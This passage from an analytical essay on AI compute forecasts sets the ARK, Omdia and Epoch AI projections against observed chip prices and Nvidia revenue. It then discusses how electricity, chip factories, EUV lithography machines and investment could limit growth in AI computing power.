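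ARK's 2024 outlook erred in the other direction. It forecast that the production cost of a unit of AI performance would fall by 53% a year, so a dollar of production cost would buy 4.5 times as much performance after two years. Epoch AI measured prices, not production costs, and found that chips bought in 2025 offered about 2.3 times the performance per dollar of those bought in 2023. Rising margins could explain the difference, but Nvidia's data-centre margin would have had to rise from 78% to about 89% in those two years, and it fell slightly. ARK uses its own unit of performance, so the comparison isn't exact, but production costs probably fell much more slowly than it expected.

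Forecasts of spending have sometimes missed by more. Omdia's forecast put the market at $207 billion in 2025 and $286 billion by 2030. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending October 2026. If 80% of that came from processors and servers, Nvidia alone was already selling them at a rate of about $344 billion a year.

### Power, factories and money

Epoch AI's first projection was that electric power would probably be the first constraint to limit growth. If the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and chips do 1.34 times as much computation per watt each year, the electricity needed for new chips grows almost 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the 30 gigawatts of early 2026 would grow to about 360 gigawatts by the start of 2030. For comparison, Dean projected that the United States would have 1,350 gigawatts of total generating capacity in 2027.

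In a later, more optimistic projection, Epoch AI argued that power was unlikely to limit training before 2028, and that developers could add solar panels with batteries, build off-grid gas generators or spread a run over several sites. Construction has also been faster than some expected. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the lead time for Meta's Hyperion at four to five years, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects the site to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and says companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about two years.

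Chip factories may be harder to expand. Packaging and memory are the tightest constraints today, but logic wafers could become one later. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023 and could use up to 40% by 2027. AI companies have grown by taking capacity from other products, but they can take that capacity only once. Dean therefore expected growth in chip production to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. With speed per unit of chip area still improving 1.35-fold a year, computing power would grow 1.7-fold a year, however much buyers could spend.

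Europe 2031 expects the main limit to be EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest patterns on chips. It assumes about 700 will exist by 2031. In theory, they could produce enough chips for 780–870 gigawatts of AI data centres from 2026 onwards, or 390–430 gigawatts if half their capacity went to other products. The forecast of about 370 gigawatts would use nearly all of the remaining half.

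If factories can't keep up with demand, extra spending mostly raises prices. Someone who forecasts computing power from spending, and expects both rapid spending growth and steady improvement in price-performance, would then overestimate it.

Spending growth may end before either limit is reached. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To invest more than that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use their reserves. You calculates that once leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, growing compute 4-fold a year would require investment to more than double annually. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to rise to about $7 trillion in 2029.

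If companies spent the same amount on each new training system, the computing power of new systems would immediately grow only as fast as price-performance. Growth in the total computing power of the world's chips would slow more gradually, because each year's purchases would still be large compared with everything bought before. If sales of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then stayed constant, the total would grow by 89% in the first year, 70% in the second and 61% in the third, and its growth rate would approach 49% only after several more years.
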